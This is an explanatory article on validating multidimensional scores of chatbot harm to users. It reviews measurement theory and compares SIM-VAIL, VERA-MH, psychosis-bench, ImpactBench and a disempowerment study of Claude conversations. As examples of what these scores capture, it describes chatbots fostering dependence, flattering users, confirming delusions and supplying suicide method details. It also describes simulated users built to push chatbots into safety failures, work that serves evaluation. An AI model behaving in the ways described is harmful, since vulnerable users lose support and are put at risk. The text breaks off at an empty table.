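# Validating multidimensional scores of harm to users in AI conversations

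## What is a conversational harm score, and what would make it valid?

A conversational harm score is a number that represents how harmful a conversation with a chatbot is to the user. Developers and researchers use these scores to compare chatbots, search logs for harmful conversations and check new models before release. Most scoring systems rate each conversation on several harm axes, each covering one kind of risk, such as reinforcing delusions, encouraging dependence or enabling self-harm. Many systems then use a stated rule to combine the axis ratings into a single number, called a composite score.

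A conversational harm score is easy to produce, but it may not measure anything. Psychologists have argued about this problem for most of a century, mainly over tests of intelligence, personality and school achievement.

### One conversation and its scores

In an invented conversation that never mentions self-harm, a man who has just moved to a new city talks to a companion chatbot late at night. He writes that he cancelled dinner with his sister so that he could chat. The chatbot replies that it is glad he stayed, and that few people understand him the way it does. Later he mentions that the songs playing in his office seem to carry messages about him. The chatbot calls this a fascinating pattern and asks which songs.

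The transcript then goes to an AI judge, a language model that reads a conversation and rates it against a written rubric. This rubric has three axes, each scored from 0 to 4. On "encourages dependence", a 0 means the chatbot supports the user's other relationships and a 4 means it repeatedly offers itself as a replacement for them. The judge gives the conversation 3 for dependence, 2 for reinforcing delusions and 0 for enabling self-harm. If the composite score is a plain average of the three, it is about 1.7.

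In another example, a chatbot gives a suicidal user details of a method. The judge rates the conversation 0 for dependence, 1 for delusions and 4 for self-harm, which again averages about 1.7. If the developer had used the highest rating instead of the average, the two conversations would have scored 3 and 4. The developer can't determine from the ratings alone which rule to use.

Human raters can do the judge's work, but more slowly. The user can also be simulated by a language model instructed to play someone with a given vulnerability and aim. Simulated users let researchers run thousands of conversations and test every chatbot on the same scenario without putting anyone at risk. But nobody in these conversations can be harmed, which limits what the resulting score can measure.

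### Behaviour, risk and harm

The 3 for dependence could describe the chatbot's behaviour, since it welcomed a cancelled dinner and praised its own understanding of the man. Anyone can check that against the transcript. The score could instead describe an increased risk that someone in his position will withdraw from other people. That forecast depends on who the user is, since the same reply may not affect a person with a full social life. Or the score could describe harm, meaning that he did withdraw and is worse off for it. Someone would have to follow up with him to establish that, because the transcript can't show what happened to him afterwards.

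*AI Safety*, the Stanford Center for Digital Health's summary of a workshop of researchers, companies, policymakers and public health experts, reports that participants wanted a similar separation, distinguishing harmful outcomes from the mechanisms that cause them and from the user's social and developmental circumstances. The usual names of the axes blur these distinctions. "Encourages dependence" describes something a chatbot does, "dependence" alone would describe a condition of the user, and "enabling self-harm" is somewhere between the two.

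A tester also has to decide whether to score a single turn, a whole conversation, a user over many conversations, or a chatbot model. Hearing "I'm glad you stayed" every night for three months may harm a user, even if hearing it once is harmless and no single conversation scores above 1. A chatbot model's score is an average over conversations, so it depends on which conversations the tester chose to run.

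The relation between two axes can also change depending on whether the unit is the chatbot or the conversation. Suppose one chatbot flatters its users and another does not. The flattering chatbot will have higher averages on both dependence and delusions, so the two axes rise together across chatbots. But within either chatbot, the conversations that foster dependence may seldom be the ones that feed delusions. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a related problem in tests of capability. When he looked for common dimensions behind the scores of many language models, one factor dominated, and it appeared to be a proxy for model size.

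### Reliability

Measurement theorists call the attribute that a tester wants to measure, and cannot observe directly, a construct. Anxiety is a construct, and so is a chatbot's tendency to encourage dependence. Before asking whether a score captures its construct, testers usually ask whether it is steady. Classical test theory, which *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* sets out for use in medicine, splits an observed score O into a true score T and a random error E:

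O = T + E

Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that is not error, or Var(T) / Var(O). If ratings over a set of conversations have a variance of 1.0 and random error accounts for 0.2 of it, reliability is 0.8. In practice, testers estimate it from agreement between judges or between repeated ratings by one judge.

"True score" is a misleading name, because T is only the average that the same procedure would give over endless repetitions. An AI judge that gives a 3 for dependence to every affectionate conversation and a 0 to every dry one has nearly perfect reliability, even though it is measuring affection rather than dependence.

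### Rival accounts of validity

That judge lacks validity. People who work on measurement disagree about what validity is, so the evidence a developer should collect depends on which definition they adopt.

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explain how to validate a test when no outside standard is good enough to check it against. An employer can check a hiring test against job performance, but there is no equivalent standard for anxiety. The tester can instead write down the laws that should relate anxiety to other variables, which Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network, and see whether the scores fit them. They imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Anxiety would explain that result, but so would academic ambition. The test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers'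 ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and close to zero with social class and vocational aims, which makes ambition look like a poor explanation.

For "encourages dependence", Cronbach and Meehl would want the network written down first. It might include the predictions that people open the app more often after high-scoring conversations and feel worse when it is down, that scores fall when the developer instructs the chatbot to point users towards their friends, and that scores have little to do with conversation length. These predictions are useful because any of them can fail. An explanation of why the rubric sounds right does not count, because "rationalization is not construct validation", as Cronbach and Meehl put it.

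They add that people who use a construct must share roughly the same network, a condition that will often be hard to meet for harm scores. If one researcher counts hidden hostility as aggressiveness and another counts only open assault, evidence that persuades the first that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the second that it does not. The same problem arises with dependence. One team may use the term to mean that the chatbot discourages other relationships, and another that it nudges the user to come back, so a single validation study could support one team's claim while refuting the other's.

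Their view of imperfect standards is more encouraging. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched their sense of hot and cold. Thermometers proved steadier than that sense and fit physical laws better, and they eventually replaced it as the standard. Human ratings of dependence could similarly serve as a rough first check on an AI judge, though not necessarily as the final standard.

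Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, widened the idea in 1989 and restated his account in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995). He argues that validity belongs to the meaning and use of scores, not to the test itself. His account covers scores for groups, situations and objects as well as people, so it can apply to a transcript or a chatbot. He names two threats to validity. A measure may be too narrow and miss part of the construct, as a dependence rubric would if it covered only remarks against the user's friends and left out pleas not to log off. A measure may also be too broad and pick up something irrelevant, like the affection in the example above. He holds that every assessment has both problems to some degree.

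Messick also wanted testers to look at consequences. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to score low on dependence, and the chatbot becomes curt with lonely people. For Messick, this result exposes a flaw in the measure if the rubric counted warmth as dependence. If the rubric was accurate and the developer values low dependence over comfort, the measure is fine and the disagreement is about policy. Cronbach and Meehl make a similar point about coaching pupils. A test remains valid as a measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves schoolwork along with scores, but it was a poor test if coaching raises only the scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats this gap between score and target as a problem common to language model benchmarks and safety training.

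Kane (2013) treats validation as checking an argument. The tester lays out each step from the raw responses to the conclusion, along with what each step assumes, and then asks how well the evidence supports it. For example, the claim that a chatbot encourages dependence and so should not go on sale requires that the judge applied the rubric correctly, that other judges give similar ratings, that the sampled conversations resemble those the chatbot will have with customers, and that simulated users provoke the same behaviour as real ones. It also requires a reason why a score above some threshold justifies holding the product back. If one step is poorly supported, only the conclusions that depend on it are undermined. Kane asks for more evidence for more ambitious claims, so a developer who claims only that "this judge flags replies that belittle the user's friends" needs far less. He also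 holds that support for an interpretation of a score does not carry over to a use of it, so the rating may be accurate and the sales ban still a mistake.

Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that "validity" should not cover both what a score means and how it is used, because the two concerns are incompatible and combining them has held back both theory and practice. Separating them seems useful for harm scores, since a safety team can learn a lot about what a rating means long before anyone has to decide on a cut-off.

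Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) reject most of this in *The Concept of Validity*. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They consider networks of correlations with other attributes irrelevant to validity, and argue that research should examine how the attribute affects the score. On this account, an axis called "encourages dependence" is valid only if it reflects a real property of the chatbot's conduct and changing that property changes the rating. Someone would have to trace how the judge arrives at a 3 and show that it responds to the pull towards reliance and not to the word "friend". A strong correlation with later loneliness would not make the axis valid if the judge was actually responding to how lonely the user sounded at the start.

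This standard is hard to meet, but researchers have begun to apply it to AI tests. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain the scores on HarmBench, a set of prompts that try to elicit dangerous answers. They used results for 81 language models on 398 prompts. If one tendency drives the results, a statistical model with one dimension should predict held-out passes and failures about as well as a model with several. The best one-dimensional model had a prediction error (log-loss, where lower is better) of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for a model with separate dimensions for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. The 81 language models, many of them related, are a small sample for this kind of analysis, and the result leaves open whether a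 refusal tendency exists. But it does undermine the practice of reading the HarmBench total as a measure of that tendency alone.

Rival accounts of validity may recommend much the same experiments for a score on a single axis. Cronbach and Meehl list experimental intervention among their methods, and Messick thought we probably learn more about a score's meaning from such experiments than from correlations. The accounts diverge on composite scores, where it is often unclear that there is a single attribute to measure.

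### Sums whose parts need not agree

Many psychological scales rest on a reflective model, in which the items are all effects of one underlying attribute. In the notation that Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, use for such items (leaving out a constant), item i is

yᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

where η is the attribute, λᵢ is how strongly the item responds to it and εᵢ is error. If the errors are independent of each other, the covariance of any two items is λᵢλⱼVar(η). So items that respond in the same direction have to correlate, and one that does not probably belongs to something else.

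A formative index works the other way round. Its parts define the total:

C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

The index-maker chooses the weights w, and the equation holds whether or not the parts correlate. Bollen and Bauldry give stressful life events as a case where the reflective model makes little sense, because changing jobs, divorcing and moving house add up to stress rather than result from it. They use the name "composite indicators" only for parts of an exact sum like C. They treat indicators that cause a separate underlying attribute, which may also have other causes, as a different type. *Comparing alternative methods of measuring cumulative risk based on multiple risk indicators* borrows a test from earlier work to help tell causes from effects, which is to imagine a change in the indicator and ask whether the attribute would change with it.

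The Apgar score for newborns shows how useful a plain sum can be. Virginia Apgar, an American anaesthetist, published it in 1953. A doctor or nurse gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour, and adds them up. These signs often worsen together in a very sick baby, but they don't have to for the score to be useful. Many healthy babies have bluish hands and feet in the first minutes and lose a point for colour while their hearts beat strongly. Dropping colour because it correlates poorly with the other signs would change what the total covers, and would not clearly improve it. The score is justified because it covers signs a clinician needs to check, and because low totals five minutes after birth go with a higher risk of death.

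A harm composite could be either kind. It may estimate a single disposition, such as a readiness to agree with whatever the user wants, that drives dependence, delusions and self-harm alike. In that case, the axes should correlate across chatbots. Or it may tally separate dangers, in which case the axes can be unrelated without making the composite less valid. A developer has to say which kind it is before looking at the correlations. Otherwise, the developer could take high correlations as proof of one underlying harmfulness and low ones as proof that the axes are distinct, and no result would count against the composite.

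A developer who treats the score as a tally still has to validate it. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, notes that a scoring rule defines a number without establishing what the number means. Validation then depends on whether the components cover the intended harms, whether the weights are defensible, and how the total relates to variables outside the score. Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2015) argue that causes alone can never determine which attribute an instrument measures, and that a researcher also needs some of the attribute's effects. For a harm composite, the obvious effects are what happens to users afterwards, which a study with simulated users cannot measure. Other fields have used composites before anyone had such data, sometimes with bad results.

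### How much validity evidence language model tests have

The wider field's record is mixed at best. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They kept the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, and 29 experts coded the papers for what each measured, how, and with what justification.

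Of the papers, 78.2% defined the concept they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, citing harmlessness as one example. The concept had several components in 61.2% of cases. An AI judge did at least part of the scoring in 17.1% of the papers. Only 16.0% estimated uncertainty or ran a statistical test when comparing results.

The reviewers found evidence of construct validity in 53.4% of the papers, but they counted generously. They accepted an author's argument that the tasks resemble real work, or that the design better captures what users intend, which Cronbach and Meehl might have called rationalisation. Fewer papers compared the benchmark with others of its kind (35.2%) or with a more realistic setting (31.2%). The coding was only moderately reliable, with chance-corrected agreement averaging 0.524 out of a possible 1 on the 46 papers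 that two reviewers coded. The review also leaves out tests that companies release without going through a conference, and it stops before most of the harm scores of 2025 and 2026 existed. Its percentages therefore describe the field those scores come from, not the scores themselves.

The case for a harm axis would be stronger with agreement between raters, factor analysis of the ratings, and experiments that change one harm at a time. It would also help to compare measurement methods, check that equal scores mean the same thing for different groups, and test whether scores are related to outcomes measured independently in real people.

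## Which harms do current scores claim to separate?

Developers and researchers divide up harm to users in very different ways. Of five scoring systems published between September 2025 and October 2026, the narrowest covers only suicide risk, while the broadest includes privacy, creativity and career advice. All but one of the five rate conversations with invented users rather than real people.

### How the five systems work

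*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, which has the most detailed mental health rubric. The study created 30 simulated users by pairing five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want from a chatbot, such as agreement with a distorted belief or permission for a risky act. Each simulated user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. The simulated users had instructions to steer the chatbot towards a safety failure, and a conversation could end early once the chatbot failed.

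In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, an AI judge rated every conversation from 1 to 10 on 39 axes, 13 of which concern mental health. Eleven of the 13 cover specific problems: enabling self-harm, sycophancy (excessive praise or agreement), reinforcing distorted beliefs, enabling risky action, feeding avoidance or reassurance-seeking, encouraging dependence, minimising symptoms, glorifying them, unsafe medical advice, harm to others, and stigma. The other two are overall ratings, one for "concerning behaviour" and one for therapeutic quality. The study uses the concerning-behaviour rating as its main measure and does not add up the axes, so in effect the judge combines the problems into one score without a written rule for doing so.

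The scoring system that covers real people comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which rated 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. Someone's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the judge rates only the potential for each kind of distortion. The judge also rates four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, reliance and dependency, and the user's vulnerability. Each of the seven axes is rated none, mild, moderate or severe. To compare topics of conversation, the paper counts a conversation if any of the three potentials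 is at least moderate, which amounts to using the highest of the three ratings.

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) covers only suicide risk and has five dimensions: whether the chatbot detects potential risk, confirms it by asking, guides the user to human care, keeps the conversation supportive, and observes the limits of what an AI should do. The judge rates each one as best practice, suboptimal but with low potential for harm, high potential for harm, or not relevant. The most severe fault sets the rating (Bentley, 2026, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*), so one serious fault counts the same as five. If the user says nothing that suggests suicide risk, the four dimensions other than detection automatically become "not relevant".

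Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations with each of 100 simulated users. They are wary of single scores, so they report the results as a grid of 20 percentages. Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH, nonetheless reports a single score of 82 for its own AI.

In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) tested eight language models on psychosis-bench, a set of 16 scripts, each 12 turns long. The user begins lonely, curious or anxious, develops a delusion, and finally asks for help in acting on it. Half the scripts state the delusion and the harmful intent openly, and the other half disguise them. From the fourth turn, a judge scores delusion confirmation from 0 for pushing back to 2 for agreeing or elaborating. From the seventh, the judge also scores harm enablement from 0 for refusing to 2 for complying fully, and gives a point for each turn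 in which the model suggests seeking help. They report the three scores separately.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is by far the largest, with 809 yes-or-no metrics drawn from 26 benchmarks. 460 metrics describe desirable behaviour, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and 349 describe undesirable behaviour, such as encouraging excessive use. A chatbot passes a metric if it shows the desirable behaviour or avoids the undesirable one. Each metric has three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version, and ten chatbots went through all of them, in 48,540 conversations. The published pass rates are grouped into 14 subareas within three broad domains.

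| System | What the judge scores | Whose conversations | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIM-VAIL | 13 mental health axes, 1 to 10 | 30 simulated users, nine chatbots | Conversation, and each exchange on its own |
| Disempowerment study | Three potentials and four amplifying factors, none to severe | Real users of Claude | Conversation |
| VERA-MH | Five suicide-safety dimensions, four categories | 100 simulated users | Conversation |
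| Psychosis-bench | Delusion confirmation (0–2), harm enablement (0–2), safety intervention (0 or 1) | 16 scripted users, eight models | Turn, in set phases |
| ImpactBench | 809 behaviours, present or absent | Simulated teenagers and adults, ten chatbots | Conversation, on one metric only |

These systems would give very different results for the man who cancelled dinner with his sister and heard messages in the office music. On SIM-VAIL, his chatbot would probably score high for encouraging dependence and for reinforcing distorted beliefs. VERA-MH would return "not relevant" five times, since he never hints at suicide. On psychosis-bench, the chatbot's description of the songs as a fascinating pattern could score 1 for keeping the conversation going or 2 for elaborating on the delusion. The ImpactBench result would depend on which metric the scenario was written for, because the judge checks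 each conversation against that metric alone.

No conversation in ImpactBench has ratings for both dependence and delusions, so an analyst can't check whether these two harms occur together. The analyst can correlate them only across the ten chatbots, which is a very small sample.

### Who chose the axes, and what they left out

Content validity is the degree to which a measure covers its construct without omitting parts of it or adding irrelevant material, the two problems Messick warned about. Test developers usually assess it by asking experts who did not write the items whether each item belongs and what is missing. Correlations can't establish content validity, because a rubric that leaves out a harm produces no ratings of that harm.

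VERA-MH's content probably has the strongest support. Its developers drew on research, clinical guidelines and suicide prevention frameworks, then invited public comment for 60 days from clinicians, AI developers and people with experience of suicidal thoughts, among others. The other mental health rubrics drew on fewer people. Three psychiatrists, all co-authors of the paper, chose SIM-VAIL's 13 axes in advance. One clinician, who is also the paper's first author, wrote and validated the scripts for psychosis-bench. Its themes follow cases reported in the media, which Au Yeung and colleagues acknowledge are not clinically validated.

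Sharma and colleagues derive their three potentials from the definition of disempowerment. They chose their four amplifying factors on a looser basis, selecting ones that stood out in early analyses and that a judge could identify from a single transcript. The single-transcript requirement is sensible given their privacy restrictions, but it tends to exclude harms that build up over months of individually harmless conversations.

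ImpactBench began with a two-day workshop, an open call for metrics and a search of existing benchmarks. A language model, Claude Opus 5, drafted metrics from each source, and the project's own experts then revised, merged or removed them. Ten of these experts also rated scenarios for 85 of the 809 metrics, with an average score of 2.97 out of 4. These ratings help assess whether a scenario tests its metric well, but not whether the 809 metrics cover the ways a chatbot can affect someone's life. That coverage depends heavily on what earlier benchmark developers cared about, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that most existing efforts concentrate on mental and emotional wellbeing.

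Comparing the scores with an independent list of harms helps show what they leave out. In *A broad taxonomy of AI chatbot harms caused to individual users*, Markham, Remfry and colleagues reviewed research and journalism from 2024 and 2025 and sorted the harms into 11 groups. Several, including loss of privacy, exposure to sexual content, financial exploitation and damage to critical thinking, have no counterpart among SIM-VAIL's 13 axes. ImpactBench covers much more of the list. VERA-MH covers very little of it, but this isn't a defect because the test claims to cover only suicide risk. Gaps matter when a score is used to claim more than its rubric covers. A low SIM-VAIL score supports the claim that a chatbot behaved well in the test's mental health scenarios, but it would be a mistake to advertise that chatbot as safe for users in general.

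Some omissions are harder to explain. SIM-VAIL's judge rated "encouragement of delusion" and "emotional manipulativeness", which both look relevant to mental health, but the supplement to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* lists them among the 26 other axes, next to items such as broken tool use. A chatbot that made its users feel guilty for logging off could therefore get a high manipulation rating that had no direct effect on its scores for the 13 axes in the main analysis.

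Rubrics can also include things that aren't harms. VERA-MH marks down replies that are robotic or full of jargon, but only to "suboptimal". More than half of ImpactBench's metrics concern benefits, so a chatbot can fail them by being unhelpful. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report the two kinds separately. Chatbots showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of conversations and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1%. Averaging the two figures would count a missed chance to teach someone the same as encouraging them to stop seeing their friends.

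### Jingle and jangle

In 1904 the psychologist Edward Thorndike warned against assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, which psychologists call the jingle fallacy. The jangle fallacy is the reverse, assuming that two things differ because they have different names.

"Reliance" has different meanings across studies, so assuming that all reliance scores measure the same harm would be a jingle fallacy. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a line of experiments in which reliance means accepting an AI's advice. For Sharma and colleagues, severe "reliance and dependency" means that the user can't function without the AI. An accountant might accept everything a chatbot suggests about spreadsheets and not mind when it goes down for a day, while a lonely user might ignore all its advice and still panic when it is offline. In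 VERA-MH, the word refers to a chatbot encouraging people to rely on it instead of on human help.

Questionnaires for users have the same problem. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) reviews several rival measures of dependence on chatbots. The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has eight items, measures dependence as one dimension and draws on research on smartphone and social media addiction. The LLM-D12, the scale translated in the Spanish study, is meant to capture qualitatively different forms of reliance. A researcher checking a dependence axis against users' reports will have to choose between these scales, and the choice could determine whether the axis appears valid.

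An axis name can even mean different things within one system. SIM-VAIL's judge rates whole conversations, and a second judge applies the same rubric to each exchange without seeing the earlier ones. The top rating on the "avoidance / reassurance loops" axis requires strong, repetitive reinforcement. A judge who sees a single exchange can tell that the chatbot offered reassurance but usually can't tell whether it has done so repeatedly. Weilnhammer and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between the two kinds of rating for overall risk, but the correlation could still be different for an axis that depends on repetition.

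The top rating on a scale can also cover different harms. In the disempowerment study, reality distortion potential is rated "severe" both when the AI confirms a delusion about a government plot and when it provides fabricated information. An invented reference in a student's essay could therefore receive the same rating as support for a delusion of persecution, though the two need different remedies.

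Attachment and reliance may be a case of jangle, where one thing is given two names. Sharma and colleagues classify "you understand me better than anyone" as attachment and "I can't get through my day without you" as reliance and dependency. SIM-VAIL has one axis for both, on which a chatbot gets the highest rating if it encourages "exclusive reliance/attachment". VERA-MH counts trying to replace human support as a fault under "guides to human care", and encouraging reliance on AI over human help as a fault under "follows AI boundaries". It is hard to think of a reply that would have only one of these faults.

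SIM-VAIL's definitions overlap in several places:

- Severe self-neglect appears under self-harm enablement, and encouraging self-neglect appears under risky action.
- Stalking is an example of both risky action and harm to others.
- A chatbot that brushes aside suicidal thoughts fits the definitions of both self-harm enablement and minimisation.
- Flattery that supports a distorted belief counts as sycophancy, and probably as belief reinforcement as well.

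The overall rating overlaps with nearly all the specific axes. When Weilnhammer and colleagues asked clinicians to rate how concerning a reply was, they explained "concerning" in the instruction sheet by listing most of the other axes, from romanticising symptoms to encouraging dependence. The AI judge's definition of overall risk also gives severe sycophancy as an example. A strong correlation between the overall rating and the specific axes is therefore partly due to how the overall rating is defined.

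Two axes can have overlapping definitions and still measure different things. For example, advice on how to follow an ex-partner home is dangerous for both the user and the ex-partner, so a careful rater could reasonably mark it under both headings. But overlap leaves more to the judge's discretion, and AI judges have a poor record of keeping criteria apart. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes that they often conflate qualities as different as fluency and relevance. It also warns that their output tends to look plausible even when it is wrong, so reading the judge's explanations is a weak check.

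### Does the axis describe the user, the chatbot or the exchange?

Some of the apparent disagreement about attachment and reliance may arise because the scores describe different parties. Sharma and colleagues describe the user's state, and a user might be attached without being reliant. SIM-VAIL's axis describes the chatbot's behaviour, and a single kind of behaviour, such as promising never to leave, could encourage both attachment and reliance. It might therefore be right to use two axes for users and one for chatbots.

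Most of SIM-VAIL's axes describe the chatbot, as do all three of psychosis-bench's. A reassurance loop describes the exchange, since it requires a user who keeps asking for reassurance and a chatbot that keeps giving it. All four amplifying factors in the disempowerment study describe the user. This difference affects comparisons between chatbots, because a companion app that attracts lonely people will have many conversations with high attachment ratings even if the app does nothing wrong. Sharma and colleagues state that the amplifying factors are not themselves disempowerment. A composite of all seven axes would lose that distinction and make a chatbot look worse merely because people turned to it in a crisis.

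On their axis for value judgement distortion potential, the published summary describes "none" mainly by what the AI does (it helps users to clarify their own values and offers several perspectives) but "severe" only by what the user does (they systematically outsource moral judgement). Suppose someone asks Claude every evening whether they are a good person and says that they trust nobody else's ethical guidance. Each time, Claude declines to give a verdict and asks what matters to them. This conversation fits both descriptions. If the judge goes by the user's behaviour, it will get the worst rating even though Claude handled it well.

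### Correlations that the scoring rules create

Belli and colleagues call VERA-MH's five dimensions "quasi-independent", and some of the dependence between them comes from the rule that switches off the last four. Suppose a chatbot fails to confirm risk in half of the conversations where there is risk, fails to guide the user to human care in half of them, and the two failures have nothing to do with each other. An analyst codes each failure as 1 and everything else, including "not relevant", as 0. Let *f* be the failure rate where there is risk (here 0.5) and *g* the share of conversations with no risk. The correlation between the two dimensions is then

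r = fg / (1 − f(1 − g))

With no risk-free conversations, *g* is 0 and so is the correlation. In VERA-MH's set, 10% of simulated users have no suicide risk, which gives a correlation of only 0.09. But Belli and colleagues note that the judge can also rate conversations from a chatbot's real users. If 99% of those involve no suicide risk, the correlation rises to about 0.50. The two failures are still unrelated wherever they can occur, so the correlation mainly reflects the difference between conversations that involve suicide risk and those that don't.

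The remedy is to leave out conversations where a dimension doesn't apply, as Belli and colleagues do when they calculate the percentages in their grid. Anyone who correlates the dimensions should do the same. Another rule, which is harder to undo, is that the judge skips to the next dimension as soon as it finds a fault. It works through up to 35 questions, starting with the most serious in each dimension. Skipping saves time and shows developers what to fix first, but it leaves no results for the skipped questions, so researchers can't use the data to test whether the questions within a dimension belong together. A validation study would need the judge to cover every question, which Belli and colleagues say is possible.

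Different failure rates are not evidence of distinct dimensions either. In Bentley's study of an earlier version, clinicians found that chatbots failed to flag risk in 1.5% of ratings and failed to ask whether the user was suicidal or unsafe in 53.3%. Noticing and asking may well be separate abilities, but the rates could also differ because asking is a harder test of the same ability, just as some questions on an algebra exam are harder than others.

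ImpactBench's subareas are also related by construction, because one metric can count towards several. A metric about financial decisions, for example, belongs to both "career and finance" and "cognition and judgment". A chatbot that does badly on it will score worse in both, so the two subareas will correlate more than they would if each had its own metrics. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that their categories overlap and present them as a way to organise results, so reading the 14 subareas as 14 separate harms would be a mistake.

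SIM-VAIL's design can also have the opposite effect and make axes look more distinct than they are. The six things its simulated users want correspond to six of the axes: belief validation, dependence, glorification, avoidance, risky action and minimisation. A simulated user who keeps asking the chatbot never to leave gives it many chances to encourage dependence and few to glorify mania. The dependence rating may then rise while the glorification rating stays low, even if the chatbot would also have glorified mania for a user who wanted that. An analyst can reduce this effect by comparing conversations in which the users wanted the same thing.

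## What does agreement between raters show?

Correlations between harm axes are hard to interpret if nobody knows how much of each rating is error. Researchers usually estimate this error by having several people, or several AI judges, rate the same conversations separately. VERA-MH, SIM-VAIL, ImpactBench and the disempowerment study all compare their AI judges with human raters, but the comparisons differ a lot in size and rigour.

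### How to count agreement

Raw percentages flatter raters, because some of their agreement is luck. For two raters who sort cases into categories, Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each used the categories as often as before, but at random. On ImpactBench, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that the majority verdict of human experts matched the AI judge in 83.3% of the cases reviewed, with a kappa of 0.667. Those figures imply a pₑ of 0.5, as would happen if the experts and the judge each said the behaviour was present about half the time. Agreement was therefore two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect, since (0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) is about 0.667.

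Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare harms. Suppose two raters each flag 5 of 100 conversations for enabling self-harm, with 3 flagged by both. They agree on 96 conversations, but they would agree on about 90.5 by chance, so kappa is only 0.58.

Krippendorff's alpha does the same job for any number of raters. It compares the disagreement observed, Dₒ, with the disagreement expected by chance, Dₑ:

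α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

It can also treat a small disagreement on an ordered scale as less serious than a large one. For both statistics, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

For numerical ratings, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which directly estimates reliability as the share of variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the conversations. The most common forms are stricter than an ordinary correlation. If one clinician scores three replies 2, 4 and 6, and another scores them 4, 6 and 8, the correlation is 1, but an ICC that counts the two-point difference between the clinicians as error is only 0.67.

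### Six clinicians and 90 conversations

The most thorough check is Bentley's study of an earlier version of VERA-MH. Ten simulated users, whose suicide risk ranged from none to immediate, each talked to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three language models each played all ten users, which made 90 conversations. The human raters were two psychologists and four counsellors or family therapists from Spring Health, the company behind VERA-MH. One psychologist and two of the others rated each conversation, without knowing which chatbot was in it.

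With five dimensions, that made 450 sets of three ratings. The clinicians were unanimous in 336 sets, split two to one in 113, and gave three different answers in one. Each set contains three pairs of ratings, and 229 of the 1,350 pairs disagreed, or 16.96%. If the clinicians had assigned the same ratings at random, about 72.24% of pairs would have disagreed. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.1696/0.7224, or 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.82. Bentley had set 0.70 as the minimum for reliable agreement.

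The remaining disagreements were often large. In the most common kind, which accounted for 63 of the 229 pairs, one clinician chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm", the opposite ends of the scale. Bentley points out that a different answer to a single question on the rating form can cause a gap this large, because the worst fault sets the rating, and that this may undermine the rubric's construct validity.

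Four language models then served as judges, using the same form. GPT-4o's ratings had an alpha of 0.81 with the clinicians' consensus, meaning the rating that at least two of the three gave. The other three judges had alphas between 0.77 and 0.82. These figures can't be compared directly with the clinicians' agreement with each other, because a majority vote removes some of the individual clinicians' errors. When Bentley added GPT-4o as a fourth rater alongside the individual clinicians, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as without it, which suggests that GPT-4o agrees with the clinicians about as well as they agree with each other.

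Agreement varied with the chatbot being rated. As a judge, GPT-4o had an alpha with the consensus of 0.92 for its own conversations and 0.71 for Gemini 3's. The clinicians also agreed with each other most about GPT-4o's conversations, and the other judges showed a similar pattern, so the difference may not be due to GPT-4o favouring itself. During practice, the clinicians had been less consistent on chatbots that gave longer, more multifaceted replies. If such replies explain the difference, agreement measured on one generation of chatbots may not hold for the next. These figures are rough because there were only 30 conversations per chatbot.

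Agreement also varied by dimension. The clinicians were not unanimous 34% of the time on "guides to human care", compared with 25% overall. The table below compares GPT-4o's ratings with the consensus, leaving out cases that either rated "not relevant". The last row is Bentley's totals minus the other three rows.

| Dimension | Clinicians' ratings of "high potential for harm" | Judge harsher than consensus | Judge more lenient |
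|---|---|---|---|
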